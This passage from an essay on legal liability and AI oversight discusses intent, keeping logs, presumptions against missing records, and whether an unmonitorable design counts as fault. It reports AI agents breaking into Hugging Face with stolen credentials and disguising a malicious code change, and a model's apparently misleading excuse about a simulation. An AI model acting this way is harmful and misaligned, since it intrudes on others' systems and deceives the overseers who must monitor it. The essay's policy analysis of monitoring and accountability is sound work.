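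According to the essay's subtitle, advances in AI capabilities "cannot come at the expense of AI scrutability". Taken strictly, this demand would have ruled out releasing Astra as it was. *Law-Following AI* (2025), an earlier paper O'Keefe worked on, proposes that developers design agents to refuse illegal actions. That proposal would also benefit from systems that people can monitor, because whether an action is illegal often depends on what the person taking it knows. An overseer checking that an agent follows such laws needs some evidence of what the agent had worked out.

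### Courts already infer intent without reading minds

A jury can conclude that a man meant to kill if it hears that he bought poison, looked up the fatal dose and hid the bottle. It doesn't need a record of his brain activity. If conduct is enough to establish intent in people, it might be enough for AI agents. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used stolen credentials and gave a malicious code change an innocent description, which would suggest intent in a human defendant.

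Investigators have an advantage with AI because they can replay a model's decision under changed conditions, which no court can do with a person. UK AISI tested Mythos 5's apparent excuse this way, returning the model to the same point many times with the supposed mistake corrected.

Judges and jurors can infer people's intentions from their acts because they are people themselves, and have a fair idea of what someone who hides a bottle is thinking. They have no such experience of language models. METR and OpenAI attributed different aims to the same agents from largely the same acts. And a single loan refusal reveals almost nothing about its reason, whether a person or a model made it.

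In *Rational Opacity* (United Nations University, 2026), Tshilidzi Marwala accepts that human institutions have always been opaque and that AI replaces one kind of opacity with another. But he argues that people can question, appeal and, with persistence, overturn a flawed human judgement, whereas a biased system that makes millions of decisions a day is too fast for ordinary appeals. However, the volume of decisions also makes bias easier to detect, since a statistician can find a pattern across thousands of cases that would be hard to prove from one loan officer's thirty files.

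The comparison with human intent shows that courts don't always need to read activations, but not that they can do without records, since the jury in the poison case still needs the receipt. For an agent, the equivalents are a log of its actions and the materials for a replay.

### Misleading text, empty pockets and deterrence

A court that obtains a model's written reasoning may believe too much of it, because the text reads like a private diary. Even Anthropic, which has far more experience with such text than a judge, at first largely believed Mythos 5's statements about a simulation. But courts know how to handle unreliable witnesses, and could ask for independent evidence before accepting a model's excuse. Excluding the text altogether would also exclude any admissions it contains.

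A harder problem is that defendants pay only after the harm, and only as much as they have. Suppose a company with assets of €1 billion runs a 1% risk of causing €100 billion in damage. The expected damage is €1 billion, but the company can lose no more than its assets, so its expected loss is €10 million. Liability therefore gives it a reason to spend on prevention only 1% of what the risk would justify.

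Weil (2026) argues in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* that three legal changes would make companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. In a 2024 paper on tort law and AI, he proposed punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a company risked a catastrophe, so that the company pays for part of the larger risk while it still has the money. Compulsory insurance would help too, and an insurer would probably ask to see the company's logs before setting a premium. When nobody can pay a victim, the EU directive lets member states use compensation schemes, preferably without public money.

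None of these measures prevents harm that money cannot repair. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, supports liability but criticises people who present it as a reason not to regulate. The two also depend on each other, because a court can order disclosure of a log only if someone kept it, and regulation is the most reliable way to ensure that logs are kept.

Strict rules may also deter useful systems. Most of the benefit of a better diagnostic model goes to patients, but under strict liability the company that developed it would pay for all of the harm. The company might decide not to sell the model, and patients it would have saved might die. Small companies would suffer most because they can't spread the cost of a lawsuit over many customers.

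This is a good reason to limit strict liability to activities with a high risk to outsiders, such as running agents that can break into computer systems. It is a weaker objection to presumptions, which a careful company can rebut. If a bank kept its inputs and the same model is still available, it might answer a claim about the applicant's district by having the model rerun a hundred times. But if no method could produce the evidence needed for a rebuttal, a presumption amounts to strict liability. Lawmakers should therefore ask why a record is missing before they decide the legal consequences.

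### Records that nobody kept and records that nobody could make

The attack on Hugging Face left both kinds of gap. OpenAI could have monitored its agents' written reasoning during the tests but didn't. Reading the agents' activations would have been much harder. Henry quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with large models, complex environments and long chains of thought. He calls the model "unread" rather than unreadable, but concedes that it didn't go unread only by choice.

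The loan case can be sorted in the same way:

| What is missing | Could somebody have kept or produced it? | A reasonable consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Log entry for the refusal | Yes, at almost no cost | Presume against the bank |
| Hidden instruction in force on 3 March | Yes, in one small text file | Presume against the provider, or against the bank if it never arranged access |
| Exact input for a replay | Yes, though keeping it raises privacy concerns | Presume against whoever deleted it early without a good reason |
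| Activations from the original run | Yes, but storage is expensive and a replay can usually replace them | None, if a replay is possible |
| A full account of why the activations led to a refusal | No, with present methods | Judge by results, or apply strict liability if the activity is dangerous enough |

German medical law offers a model for the first three rows. Doctors must document important treatment. If a patient's file doesn't record a necessary measure, or the doctor failed to keep the file, the court presumes that the doctor didn't take that measure. The patient doesn't have to show that the doctor meant to destroy evidence, so the rule also covers records that nobody ever made. If the same rule applied to the bank, a court would presume that no human had reviewed a refusal unless the bank had logged the review.

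Such a rule needs a clear duty to keep the record in question, or companies would store everything out of fear. It should also allow for deletion that privacy law requires, so that a provider doesn't lose a case because it removed an applicant's data at the applicant's request.

The last row will change over time. Once a method for reading activations works reliably on a type of question and costs little, a gap that was unavoidable will become avoidable if the provider doesn't use the method or doesn't keep what it needs to use it later.

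### Whether choosing an unreadable design is fault

A company can also create the second kind of gap by choosing a design that moves more reasoning out of text. The harm is foreseeable. Constantin notes that OpenAI's chief scientist helped write the 2025 warning in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. A company whose senior staff signed that warning would struggle to argue otherwise in court.

Under American product law, many courts treat a design as defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk of harm. A claimant might use this test to argue that the developer could have sold a slightly slower or more expensive version that reasoned in text. Because the test compares the design with an actual alternative, it would not make every language model defective.

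The claimant would still have to show that the design caused the harm. This is possible for a days-long intrusion, since a monitor that could read the agents' plans might have stopped them. The loan applicant can't show it, because the model could have weighed the applicant's district without mentioning it under either design. The applicant lost only a chance to prove that the model did so.

If readable reasoning would probably have allowed someone to prevent the harm, a company's choice to give it up without a good reason should count as fault. If the choice only made the case harder to prove, the company should bear the burden of proof, as Danfoss did for its pay system, but should still be able to win by showing that its results were lawful.

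Courts may struggle to determine what a company chose. A judge would hesitate to call better pretraining negligent, even if it makes models harder to monitor. Adding many loops between tokens is a more deliberate decision, as is releasing a model after tests have shown that its reasoning has become less informative. A developer that recorded the alternatives it considered, and why it rejected them, could offer that record as evidence.
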